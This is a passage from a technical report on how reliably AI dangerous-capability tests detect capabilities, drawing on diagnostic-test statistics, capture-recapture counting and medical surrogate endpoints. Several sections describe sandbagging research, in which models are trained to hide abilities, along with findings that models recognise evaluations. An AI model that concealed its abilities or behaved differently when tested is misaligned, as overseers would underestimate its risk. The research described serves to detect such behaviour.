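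Companies' published policies are little help in choosing a margin. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins, and that better scaffolds may require new safeguards even when the model has not changed. The median score on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers much more than elicitation, was 17%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 39%. The ratings cover written commitments, so a company's tests could be better or worse than its score suggests.

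A margin also has to cover improvements that nobody has invented yet. In *forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to predict such improvements for risk assessments, and they acknowledge that their work involves a lot of guesswork. Developers who run a model on their own computers need to guess less, because they can watch how customers use it, test it again when better methods appear and restrict access if necessary. A developer who has released a model for download cannot take it back, so the margin must be large enough to cover every improvement that users may find later.

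## What a failed capability test rules out

A model that fails a test for a dangerous capability may lack the capability, or the testers may have missed it. Negative diagnostic tests in medicine have the same problem. Sensitivity and specificity, used above for graders, apply here to the whole test. Sensitivity is the probability that a model with the capability passes, and specificity is the probability that a model without it fails.

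To use these, an analyst must turn ability into a yes-or-no question about a defined attacker, such as whether the ransomware group could use the model to raise its chance of a break-in from 0.6 to 0.8. The capability is present if the ability available to that group, θ plus the elicitation gap δ, is high enough. If δ is large, the test can therefore miss the capability even when it measures θ perfectly.

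### Updating on a negative result

Suppose that the analyst gives the capability a prior probability of 0.20 and that the test has a specificity of 0.95. After a negative result, Bayes' rule gives

P(present | negative) = 0.20 × (1 − sensitivity) / [0.20 × (1 − sensitivity) + 0.80 × 0.95].

With a sensitivity of 0.90, the probability that the capability is present after a failed test is 0.02/0.78, or about 0.03. With a sensitivity of 0.60, it is 0.08/0.84, or about 0.10. The table also shows the Bayes factor in favour of absence, specificity/(1 − sensitivity), and the average yearly damage that the possible capability adds in the ransomware model, which is $6.8 million before the test.

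| Sensitivity | Bayes factor for absence | Probability that the capability is present | Expected extra damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9.5 | 0.03 | $0.9 million |
| 0.60 | 2.4 | 0.10 | $3.3 million |
| 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.16 | $5.3 million |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.20 | $6.8 million |

In the last row, the test flags capable models no more often than incapable ones, so a negative result changes nothing.

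Specificity matters much less after a failed test. If it fell from 0.95 to 0.80, the probability in the first row would still be about 0.03. After a positive result, the same fall would reduce the probability that the capability is present from 0.82 to 0.53.

Sensitivity also depends on how far a model is above the danger threshold, so a single figure won't fit every model. Suppose again that δ follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5, and that a model becomes dangerous when the attacker can get it to solve 60% of the exercises. If the developer acts only when the test score itself reaches 60%, the test will miss nearly every model just above the threshold but catch about 86% of models one unit higher on the ability scale. A sensitivity measured on very strong models would therefore be too high for borderline ones, where the decision is hardest.

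### Why success and failure count differently

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because somebody may later find a way to make a model succeed at a task it failed. Their main example is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws in one class. When other researchers put the same model in a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with repeated attempts.

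*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that contains a French dictionary wouldn't count as reasonable in a translation test, because it supplies the ability being tested. Under this definition, one successful prompt shows that a capability is present, but testers would have to rule out every reasonable prompt to show that it is absent.

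A failed capability test doesn't prove that a model lacks the capability, but it is evidence of absence whenever capable models fail less often than incapable ones. That evidence is useful in a risk model, which needs probabilities rather than proof. In *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, Rydevik, Innocent and McKendrick (2018) describe a similar asymmetry in inspections of cattle for tuberculosis. Typical lesions in a dead animal, followed by identification of the bacterium, generally count as proof of infection. Finding no lesions proves little, because they may be too small to see, but a carcass with no visible lesions is still less likely to come from an infected animal than a carcass picked at random. Passing a capability test isn't always conclusive either, since leaked answers or cheating can produce a false positive.

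Barnett and Thiergart accept that a negative result could in principle support a conclusion about human misuse, if the evaluators acted as a bounding adversary and drew more capability out of the model than attackers could. Special access to the model can give evaluators that advantage, but they lose it if attackers can download or steal the model. Even with special access, evaluators may not match a state's resources. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that evaluations were missing capabilities or important routes to harm.

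The same failed test can therefore be strong evidence about amateurs and weak evidence about a state. Its strength also depends on what the testers did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risk does not imply that the risk is low, and notes that a red team's findings depend on factors including its members, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools. Without a record of these, an analyst has little reason to prefer a sensitivity of 0.90 to one of 0.60. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that the tests available at the time could not rule out a given harmful capability. A good test could still reduce the probability of that capability from 20% to 3%.

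### Waiting for later discoveries

Measuring a test's sensitivity directly requires running it on models that have the capability and counting how many it detects. But identifying those models first would take a better test, whose own sensitivity is also unknown. Rydevik and colleagues call the corresponding problem with diagnostic tests a "Catch-22".

Evaluators can estimate a test's sensitivity by waiting to see what users and researchers discover after a model's release. Any dangerous capability they find that the earlier test didn't flag counts as a miss. Suppose that tests flagged a capability in nine models and later use revealed it in a tenth. The estimated sensitivity is 9/10. This estimate is too high if some misses are never discovered. If five more models have the capability and nobody has noticed, the true sensitivity is 9/15, or 0.60.

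Such gaps are likely, because criminals have no reason to publish what they find, and people may look less hard at a model that testers have declared safe. People have had less time to make discoveries about recent models, too. But an analyst can also count too many misses. A discovery that required a scaffold nobody could have built at the time of the test is a miss only if the analyst's question covered future attackers.

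### Planting a capability

Researchers can also test models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They could confirm the ability with the password, then try to recover it without the password. On tasks that required long answers, such as programming, further training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the ability. On a multiple-choice test, recovery took a few hundred examples. Training on poor examples recovered less, and they warn that the method may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the examples.

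Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a blinded version of this experiment in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* ("sandbagging" means concealing one's true ability). One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on at least one test. A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify those two. It classified only one of the five models correctly, catching one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three ordinary ones. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

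One detection out of two is compatible with almost any sensitivity, because the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 99%. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate detection rates from the ten models in their main game and an earlier trial. Testers would need 29 detections in a row, on independent models, to be 95% confident that their sensitivity was above 90%. The two underperforming models in the main game were not independent, because both came from the same original model.

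The second team restored full performance in every underperforming model by training it on one correct demonstration of the task. The same training sometimes improved ordinary models too, so an improvement did not show which kind a model was. This matters less for a risk estimate, which depends on the ability an attacker could reach, regardless of why it did not appear in the test.

Estimates from planted capabilities assume that natural ones are equally hard to find. Taylor and colleagues caution that their models may be easier to restore than models that underperform without being made to. Software engineers had the same problem decades ago, when they planted errors in programs to see what share testers would find. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, reports the objection that planted errors are much easier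 to find than real ones. Researchers still use planted capabilities because they have nothing better. For example, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tests a new elicitation method on them.

### Two imperfect tests

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two imperfect tests can be enough to estimate the sensitivity and specificity of both, even when nobody knows which subjects have the disease. Both tests must cover every subject in two populations. For AI, the populations could be a group of older models and a group of newer ones, and the tests could be a red team and a set of automated exercises.

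Each model then has one of four outcomes: positive on both tests, on the first only, on the second only, or on neither. If a share π of the group has the capability, the probability of two positives is

P(+,+) = π × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂),

where Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of each test. The other outcomes have similar formulas. The four probabilities add up to 1, so each group provides three independent numbers and two groups provide six. There are also six unknowns, namely two sensitivities, two specificities and the value of π in each group. The equations have a second solution in which "present" and "absent" change places, which the analyst can reject by assuming that the tests are better than chance.

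Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. They estimated infection rates of 3% in the school district and 72% in the sanatorium, and a sensitivity of about 97% for both tests. The sanatorium study also included direct estimates of the sensitivities, from 362 patients with confirmed tuberculosis, which were nearly the same. This is only a partial check, since both sets of estimates rely on that study.

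The method needs three assumptions, and each could fail for AI models:

- The two groups must have different shares of capable models. In a study of a parasitic disease in African livestock, *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, the researchers had planned to use live and slaughtered animals as the two populations. The observed infection rates were too similar, so they merged the groups and relied on informative priors instead.
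- Each test must be equally accurate in both groups. A group of stronger models will probably contain more that are far above the danger line, and these are easier to detect.
- The tests must err independently once the true answer is fixed. Hui and Walter considered this reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test.

Six equations for six unknowns leave no information to check any of this. Sample size is another obstacle. Rydevik and colleagues simulated trials with 10,000 to 100,000 cattle because they needed to establish a specificity above 99.85%. A less precise estimate could be acceptable for a test of dangerous capabilities, but there are few leading models, and many of the others are modified copies of one another.

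### Counting what several teams missed

Capture-recapture avoids the need for many models by counting capabilities within one. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations, and *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces the basic formula to Petersen's work on fish in 1896 and Lincoln's on waterfowl in 1930. If one team finds n₁ dangerous capabilities, a second finds n₂, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

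N = n₁ × n₂/m.

Suppose the teams find 12 and 10 capabilities, with eight in common. The estimated total is 15, of which they have found 14, so one is probably missing. If they had only four in common, the estimate would be 30, with 12 still missing. The overlap also gives each team's sensitivity. In the first case, the first team found eight of the second team's ten, or 80%.

The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that all capabilities are equally easy to find. Suppose a model has ten easy capabilities, which each team finds with probability 0.9, and ten hard ones, which each team finds with probability 0.1. On average, each team finds ten capabilities, and about eight of these are found by both. The estimated total is about 12, which is roughly how many the teams have found between them. The search therefore looks complete, although neither team has found about eight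 of the capabilities.

Briand and colleagues tested such estimates on software documents with a known number of defects, which NASA professionals had inspected. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and underestimates could be large. With four or more, they recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Four independent teams would be expensive for a dangerous-capability evaluation, and if they divided the work to avoid duplication, the small overlap would make the estimate too high. The estimate also cannot include capabilities that none of the teams thought to look for.

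### Tests that miss the same things

The most serious problem for both methods is that evaluations often share prompts, scaffolds and ideas about what to look for. Suppose that 100 models have a capability and that two tests each detect 60 of them, with no false positives. If the tests were independent, both would detect 36 of the models and both would miss 16. If they use the same scaffold, they might instead both detect 54 and both miss 34. Capture-recapture would then give an estimate of 60 × 60/54, or about 67 capable models, and a sensitivity of 54/60, or 0.90. The Hui–Walter equations would give the same answer and fit the data perfectly, though the true sensitivity is 0.60.

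The error grows when an analyst combines the results. With a prior of 0.20, two negative results from independent tests with a sensitivity of 0.90 would reduce the probability of the capability to about 0.2%. The correct figure for the tests in the example is 8%, about 30 times higher. A single negative result would reduce the probability to 9%, so the second test adds almost nothing.

Using more tests doesn't reliably reveal that some of them miss the same cases. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four diagnostic tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. Analysing the data as if all four were independent overestimated the sensitivity of the two related tests by a median of 0.09, and by about 0.40 or more in the worst few per cent of cases. Standard checks identified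 the right pair only 10–12% of the time and wrongly implicated the other two tests 50–65% of the time.

Analysts therefore have to judge dependence mainly from how the tests work. A red team with its own tools and a developer that retrains the model are more likely to make different errors than two teams running the same exercises. Even very different tests may miss the same capability if the model underperforms whenever it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models distinguish evaluations from ordinary use well above chance. But recognition may not change the result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

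### How late a detection may come

A developer tests a series of improving models, so a miss may only delay detection. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a theoretical model of this process. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and assume that there are no false positives. The estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test has detected, so it is always a lower bound. If the true level has reached D, the probability that the tests have detected nothing above level x is

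exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from x to D,

where r(u) is the rate at which the tests detect danger around level u.

In the paper's main example, the danger threshold is 5 and AI progresses to level 10. With a detection rate of 0.5 at every level, the probability of missing the crossing altogether is exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 0.08. When the tests do detect the crossing, they are 1.5 units of progress late on average. Quadrupling the detection rate cuts this average delay to 0.5 units. If the rate is instead 0.5 up to level 6 and 0.1 beyond it, perhaps because nobody has paid for harder tests, the probability of a complete miss rises to about 0.4. That probability exceeds 0.8 if the threshold is well beyond the level where testing becomes sparse.

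If evaluators concentrate all their effort beyond the threshold, they get little warning that danger is rising. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level of AI and tests for more severe dangers. This seems sensible, but their numbers are illustrative. They acknowledge that detection rates are hard to infer from real evaluations, and the constant rates in their examples ignore the possibility that every test misses a danger for the same reason. If there were a 20% chance of that, the probability of a miss in the main example would rise from 0.08 to about 0.27, and more tests of the same kind could never reduce it below 0.20.

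*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025), a short follow-up at the AI ethics conference AIES, simulated testing from 2025 to 2030. Harder tasks cost more, and evaluators dropped the hardest ones when money ran short. Estimates that summed success rates, weighted by difficulty, detected dangerous models late and sometimes never. Estimates of ability from a logistic curve, similar to those in item response theory, showed no such lag. The comparison favours the second method because the simulated models' success rates followed the kind of curve it assumes. The simulation also leaves out under-elicitation, which would delay detection under either method.

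## Why surrogate endpoints failed in medicine

Even a capability test that missed nothing would not measure harm. Using a benchmark score to estimate a criminal group's chance of success is much like judging a heart drug by a blood test. The blood test is a surrogate endpoint, an easily measured outcome used in place of the outcome that matters, which in medicine is usually illness or death. For some surrogates, researchers later ran trials large enough to count deaths as well.

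### Heart drugs that improved the reading

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress the extra beats, the surrogate endpoint, also prevent deaths. Investigators first gave patients one or more of three drugs and measured the effect with a portable heart monitor. Of the 2,309 patients recruited by March 1989, 1,727 had responded to a drug and gone on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo. The main trial therefore compared survival only among patients whose extra beats a drug had already reduced.

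The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months, during which 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The relative risk was 2.5 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5), and there was about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped the part of the trial that involved these two drugs. In a later count of 1,498 patients, 63 had died on the drugs and 26 on placebo. Nonfatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were about equally common in both groups, so doctors watching for side effects would have had little warning.

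Torcetrapib raises HDL cholesterol, and people with high HDL tend to have a lower risk of heart disease. The ILLUMINATE trial gave a statin to 15,067 people at high cardiovascular risk, and half of them also took torcetrapib. After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL had risen by 72% and their LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, had fallen by 25%. The trial ended early, on 2 December 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days, according to *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that major cardiovascular events occurred in 6.2% of patients on torcetrapib and 5.0% of those on the statin alone. In the torcetrapib group 1.2% of patients died, compared with 0.8% in the other group.

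Nobody is sure why torcetrapib increased deaths. The drug raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 mmHg, and the review *HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies* attributes the deaths mainly to that. But the American College of Cardiology reports that patients whose blood pressure rose most had lower mortality than the rest. This doesn't rule out blood pressure as the cause, because those patients may have differed from the rest in other ways. The investigators also suggested aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, and harm from the drug's intended mechanism as possible causes.

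If torcetrapib was simply toxic, its failure is weak evidence about whether raising HDL helps. A related drug, dalcetrapib, provides a better test. It raised HDL by 31–40% without changing LDL, but did not improve cardiovascular outcomes.

### The wider record

These trials are famous because the results were so bad, and other surrogates have done well. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives blood pressure as the standard example. Patients can't feel the effect of lowering it, but several large trials had shown that lowering it reduces heart attacks and strokes. Makers of new blood pressure drugs therefore only had to show that the drugs lowered blood pressure.

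Surrogate endpoints have a mixed record in cancer. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) lists several settings, including colon cancer and melanoma treated by surgery, in which the time until relapse or death is a good surrogate for overall survival. In most advanced solid tumours, neither tumour shrinkage nor the time until the disease gets worse has met the same standard. A good surrogate can save years of waiting for results. In one form of early breast cancer, for example, it takes about six years for 20% of patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die.

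Surrogates have also failed for drugs already in wide use. US and European regulators approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in 1999 and 2000 because it improved blood sugar. According to *Surrogate endpoints in trials*, later studies, including one that followed 4,447 patients for six years, found no cardiovascular benefit and more hospital admissions for heart failure. The drug left the European market in 2010. The same article reports that trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overstate benefits by more than 40% on average, although the lower bound of the 95% interval is 5%.

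The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows for some of this uncertainty in its rules. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug because of its effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit, but must show the benefit itself to get full approval. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* that many of these drugs never get full approval. This can happen because the surrogate wrongly predicted a benefit or because the later trial was too small or never finished, so the share of drugs that get full approval is only a rough guide to how often surrogates predict benefit correctly.

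### From correlation to Prentice's conditions

Correlation with the true outcome is the weakest argument for using a surrogate. Extra heartbeats did correlate with the true outcome. Doctors can use such a correlation to identify patients at risk, but a treatment can change the surrogate without changing whatever put them at risk.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter definition. A surrogate is valid for a treatment if a test for an effect on the surrogate is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome. As Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set them out, Prentice's conditions are:

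1. The treatment affects the true outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment provides no further information about the true outcome, so P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The fourth condition is the most demanding because it requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect. Buyse and Molenberghs check all four conditions using a trial of interferon for an eye disease that gradually destroys vision. The true outcome was losing at least three lines on an eye chart after a year, and the surrogate was losing at least two lines after six months.

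| | Placebo | Interferon |
|---|---|---|
| Lost two lines by six months | 38 of 103 (37%) | 47 of 87 (54%) |
| Lost three lines by one year | 39 of 103 (38%) | 47 of 87 (54%) |
| Lost three lines, among those who had lost two at six months | 30 of 38 (79%) | 38 of 47 (81%) |
| Lost three lines, among those who had not | 9 of 65 (14%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |

Interferon did harm, and the surrogate showed it six months early. The first two rows meet the first two conditions. Comparing the last two rows shows that the surrogate predicts the true outcome very well, which meets the third. Within each of those rows, the difference between placebo and interferon is small enough to be due to chance, so the data also meet the fourth condition.

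But a small trial can easily seem to meet that condition, because it can miss a remaining effect. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that these conditions ignore factors that influence both the surrogate and the true outcome, so meeting the conditions doesn't establish that the effect on the surrogate produces the effect on the true outcome.

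A drug can also change a surrogate with more than two levels without changing the number of bad outcomes, even when the surrogate captures everything relevant about the drug. In an invented example from Buyse and Molenberghs, patients with a low, middle or high reading have a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a bad outcome, whether or not they take the drug. The drug moves 100 of 500 patients from middle to low and another 100 from middle to high. The two shifts cancel out, and 280 patients have a bad outcome with or without the drug.

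### The proportion explained

Since a surrogate rarely captures everything, Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed in 1992 to measure how much it captures:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect after adjusting for the surrogate)/(total effect).

In the eye trial, interferon's total effect on the log odds of losing three lines was 0.66. Adjusting for vision at six months reduced it to about 0.36, so the surrogate explains roughly 45% of the effect. But the adjusted effect has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 1.1, so the surrogate could explain all of the effect or none of it. Buyse and Molenberghs conclude that this proportion is useful only when the treatment has an overwhelmingly clear effect on the true outcome, which is rare.

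The proportion explained can also exceed 100%, so it isn't really a proportion. Suppose a drug saves ten lives per 1,000 patients by improving the surrogate but causes eight deaths by damaging the liver. The net effect is two lives saved, and the surrogate accounts for ten, so the proportion explained is 500%.

Buyse and Molenberghs suggest reporting two other quantities. The first is the association between the surrogate and the true outcome among patients given the same treatment. The second is the relative effect, which is the treatment's effect on the true outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. In the eye trial, the relative effect is 0.66/0.70, or 0.94. A researcher could multiply a new drug's effect on the surrogate by 0.94 to predict its effect on vision after a year. This assumes the ratio is the same for the new drug, which a single trial cannot test.

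### Comparing effects across trials

With many trials, researchers can check whether the ratio holds. They plot each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate along one axis and its effect on the true outcome along the other, and fit a line:

effect on true outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate + error.

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in effects on the true outcome that this line accounts for. A high value means that effects on the surrogate predict effects on the true outcome across many trials, a property called trial-level surrogacy. Each point is an estimate with random error, which flattens the line as noisy test scores do, so the analysis has to allow for that error.

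A surrogate can predict how individual patients will fare without predicting how a treatment will affect their outcomes. Some breast cancer patients have drug treatment before surgery, and in some of them the surgeon then finds no cancer left. Buyse and colleagues describe an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, in which patients with no cancer left had less than half the rate of later relapse, death and similar events that other patients had. Across the trials, however, the treatment's effect on the share of patients with no cancer left had almost no relation to its effect on later events (R² = 0.03). In trials of a different breast cancer treatment, the R² was 0.85 when time until relapse or death was the surrogate for survival, though that surrogate has an advantage because it already counts deaths.

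The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that would let researchers predict, with 95% confidence, some benefit on the true outcome in a new trial. A high R² doesn't by itself show how large that effect must be. Suppose that past trials fit a line through zero, with survival improving by 5 points for every 10-point improvement in the surrogate, and that predictions for a new trial have a margin of 4 points either way. The threshold is then 8 points, since 0.5 × 8 − 4 = 0. If the margin were 10 points, the threshold would be 20, and the surrogate couldn't be used to predict a benefit with that confidence in a field where no drug improves it by more than 15.

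### How the causal link breaks

The trial-level approach can show that a surrogate predicts badly but not why. Thomas Fleming and David DeMets, in a 1996 article on misleading surrogates, described four ways in which the causal link can break:

- The surrogate is not on the causal path from the disease to the outcome. It accompanies the illness, and changing it does nothing.
- The disease harms patients by several routes, and the treatment affects only the one that runs through the surrogate. The reading then improves more than the patient does.
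- The treatment works by a route that bypasses the surrogate, so the reading misses some or all of the benefit.
- The treatment also affects the outcome in ways unrelated to the disease, for example by being toxic.

Dalcetrapib's results fit the first description, and torcetrapib's extra deaths probably fit the fourth. The heart rhythm drugs are harder to place. In the later count, irregular heartbeats caused 27 of the 37 extra deaths, so the drugs seem to have promoted fatal rhythm disturbances while suppressing the minor ones the monitor recorded. The investigators could not identify the mechanism.

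Buyse and colleagues add that an otherwise accurate surrogate can fail because people act on it. If surgeons find remaining cancer, doctors may give stronger drugs afterwards. The group that did worse on the surrogate then gets more follow-up treatment, and survival may end up the same in both groups.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can harm patients on average even when it improves a surrogate endpoint and improving that endpoint helps patients on average. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) calls this the surrogate paradox. An invented example with 1,000 patients shows that it can happen even when the treatment has no toxicity and affects patients only through the surrogate.

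700 of the patients have a 90% chance of surviving whatever their reading. The other 300 have a 90% chance with a good reading and a 50% chance with a bad one. The treatment improves the readings of the first group and worsens those of the second.

| Patients | Good readings, untreated | Good readings, treated | Survivors, untreated | Survivors, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 for whom the reading doesn't matter | 200 | 600 | 630 | 630 |
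| 300 for whom it matters | 240 | 90 | 246 | 186 |
| All 1,000 | 440 | 690 | 876 | 816 |

The treatment raises the share of patients with good readings by 25 percentage points. If everyone had a good reading, 900 of 1,000 patients would survive, compared with 780 if nobody did, a difference of 12 percentage points. Multiplying the two averages (0.25 × 0.12) predicts 30 more survivors. The treatment actually leads to 60 fewer, because the average improvement in readings comes entirely from patients who gain nothing from it.

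Correlations between readings and survival would not reveal the problem, because patients with good readings survive more often in both groups, as they would if the surrogate were useful. Among untreated patients, 90% of those with good readings survive, compared with 86% of those with bad readings. Among treated patients, the figures are 90% and 63%. Prentice's fourth condition fails because patients with bad readings survive less often if treated, but a researcher can see that only by recording who survives.

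### What a surrogate is valid for

Prentice's definition includes the treatment as well as the surrogate and the true outcome, so a surrogate is valid only for a particular class of treatments. Trials of drugs designed to lower blood pressure established it as a surrogate. A drug with a new mechanism may affect patients in ways those drugs did not, and Dean and colleagues point out that nobody can test for this without data on the true outcome.

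The class can also change while the surrogate and the disease stay the same. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease gets worse was once an excellent surrogate for survival. Ten trials with 1,744 patients gave a trial-level R² of 0.98 (95% interval 0.88 to 1.00), at a time when only one family of drugs was available to patients who got worse. A later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients gave 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68). The intervals don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the growing choice of later treatments weakened the link.

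Researchers can learn how well a surrogate works only from cases in which they observed both the surrogate and the true outcome, and even then they learn only about averages. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that no number of randomised trials would show how a treatment's effects on the two are related in individual patients, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

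A small number of complete cases, in which both the surrogate and the true outcome are measured, can correct an estimate based on the surrogate if they come from the population being studied. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) describes methods that combine a few such cases with many where only the surrogate is available. In the simplest version, the researcher averages the surrogate's predictions over everyone, then adds the average difference between outcome and prediction in the complete cases. Suppose a blood test predicts 80% survival among 10,000 patients on a new drug. If the researcher follows up 200 of them, chosen at random, and 72% survive where the test had predicted 80%, the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 72%. If the 200 had instead been taking an older drug, the eight-point correction would reflect the test's error for that drug, and it could be too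 large, too small or in the wrong direction for the new one.

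## Whether benchmark scores predict outcomes outside the benchmark

Researchers could check an AI benchmark the way medical researchers check a surrogate endpoint, treating each new model or product change as a trial. Each trial provides a pair of numbers, the change's effect on the score and on the outcome that matters. A company that tests changes on its own customers can collect hundreds of these pairs. For hazardous laboratory work, only one trial so far has been large enough to provide a useful pair.

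### Treating each change as a trial

Companies often compare two versions of a product with an A/B test, which gives each version to randomly chosen users. These tests take time, so a company may prefer to rely on an automated evaluation. Schultzberg works out when it can, using the example of an AI agent that answers customers' questions. The evaluation grades a sample of the agent's replies. The outcome that matters is whether customers solve their problem without human help and don't come back within seven days.

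An evaluation can be valid in four different senses, depending on what the company compares.

| What the company compares | What would count as evidence of validity |
|---|---|
| Individual replies | The grader and human judges agree on which replies are good |
| Different AI models | People prefer the models that score higher |
| Users within one A/B test | Once the quality of a user's replies is known, the product version gives no further information about the outcome |
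| Changes to the product | Changes that raise the score more also improve the outcome more |

Deciding whether to release a change requires trial-level surrogacy, the evidence in the last row. A grader could agree perfectly with human judges while customers kept leaving because the replies were too slow. Schultzberg also proves that the last two rows are independent. An evaluation can meet Prentice's conditions within every A/B test and still give no information about whether the next change will help, and the reverse is also possible.

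To estimate how much a new model raises a criminal group's chance of success, p, a risk analyst likewise needs past cases in which one model replaced another and somebody measured the change in both the benchmark score and p.

The past cases must also resemble the new one. Suppose a company makes two kinds of change equally often, and within each kind the effects on score and outcome are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1. If one kind averages three points worse on both measures and the other three points better, pooling them gives an R² of 0.81. The company would trust the evaluation even though its scores can't predict which changes of the same kind will have better outcomes.

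Schultzberg regards validating a benchmark across AI models of very different ability as the extreme case of this mistake. Strong models probably score higher than weak ones and help criminals more, but that doesn't show that score differences among strong models predict anything.

### Ship, test or kill

Under Schultzberg's rule, the company uses a change's measured effect on the evaluation to estimate the probability that the change improves the outcome. It ships the change without an A/B test if that probability is at least some threshold, such as 90%, drops the change if the probability is at most 10%, and otherwise runs an A/B test.

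If the effects on score and outcome follow a joint normal distribution, the predictions lie on a straight line, like the one fitted across medical trials. In Schultzberg's illustration, the average change raises the score by 0.5 percentage points and the outcome by 0.05, the trial-level R² is 0.6, and the line has a slope of about 0.093. A change that raises the score by 2.94 points, which is 2.44 more than average, has a predicted effect on the outcome of 0.05 + 0.093 × 2.44, or about 0.28 points. The standard deviation around that prediction is 0.22, so the probability of no improvement is 10%. The company ships changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 points and drops those that lower it by at least 3.02. About 14% of changes meet the first threshold and 6% meet the second, and the other 80% still need an A/B test. With an R² of 0.3, the company could ship fewer than 3% of changes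 without a test.

The company has to estimate the line from its own past changes, and the estimate can be wrong even with a long history. In simulations with a 5% limit, a company following the rule shipped unhelpful changes about 3% of the time on average, but the rate exceeded the limit in 20% of simulated histories with 100 past changes and in 6% of those with 400.

### A precise evaluation that predicted almost nothing

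Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested alternative headlines for the same article on its readers. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked. After exclusions, the analysis covered 183 tests.

Both measurements were precise, with reliability ratios of 0.93 for the judge's ratings and 0.74 for clicks. Yet the trial-level R², corrected for noise, was only 0.023. If the normal model holds, a new headline with a clarity gain two standard deviations above average would have about a 62% chance of an above-average effect on clicks, compared with 50% for an unrated headline. The rule would have shipped a headline without an A/B test only if it gained at least 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so every headline went to a test.

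This is not strong evidence against AI judges in general, because Schultzberg deliberately used a judge that rated clarity, and readers may be more likely to click on a headline that holds something back. The relationship could also differ between kinds of headline change, but 9 to 27 tests of each kind were too few to tell. The result does show that precision cannot substitute for validity, since more ratings per headline would have barely changed the R².

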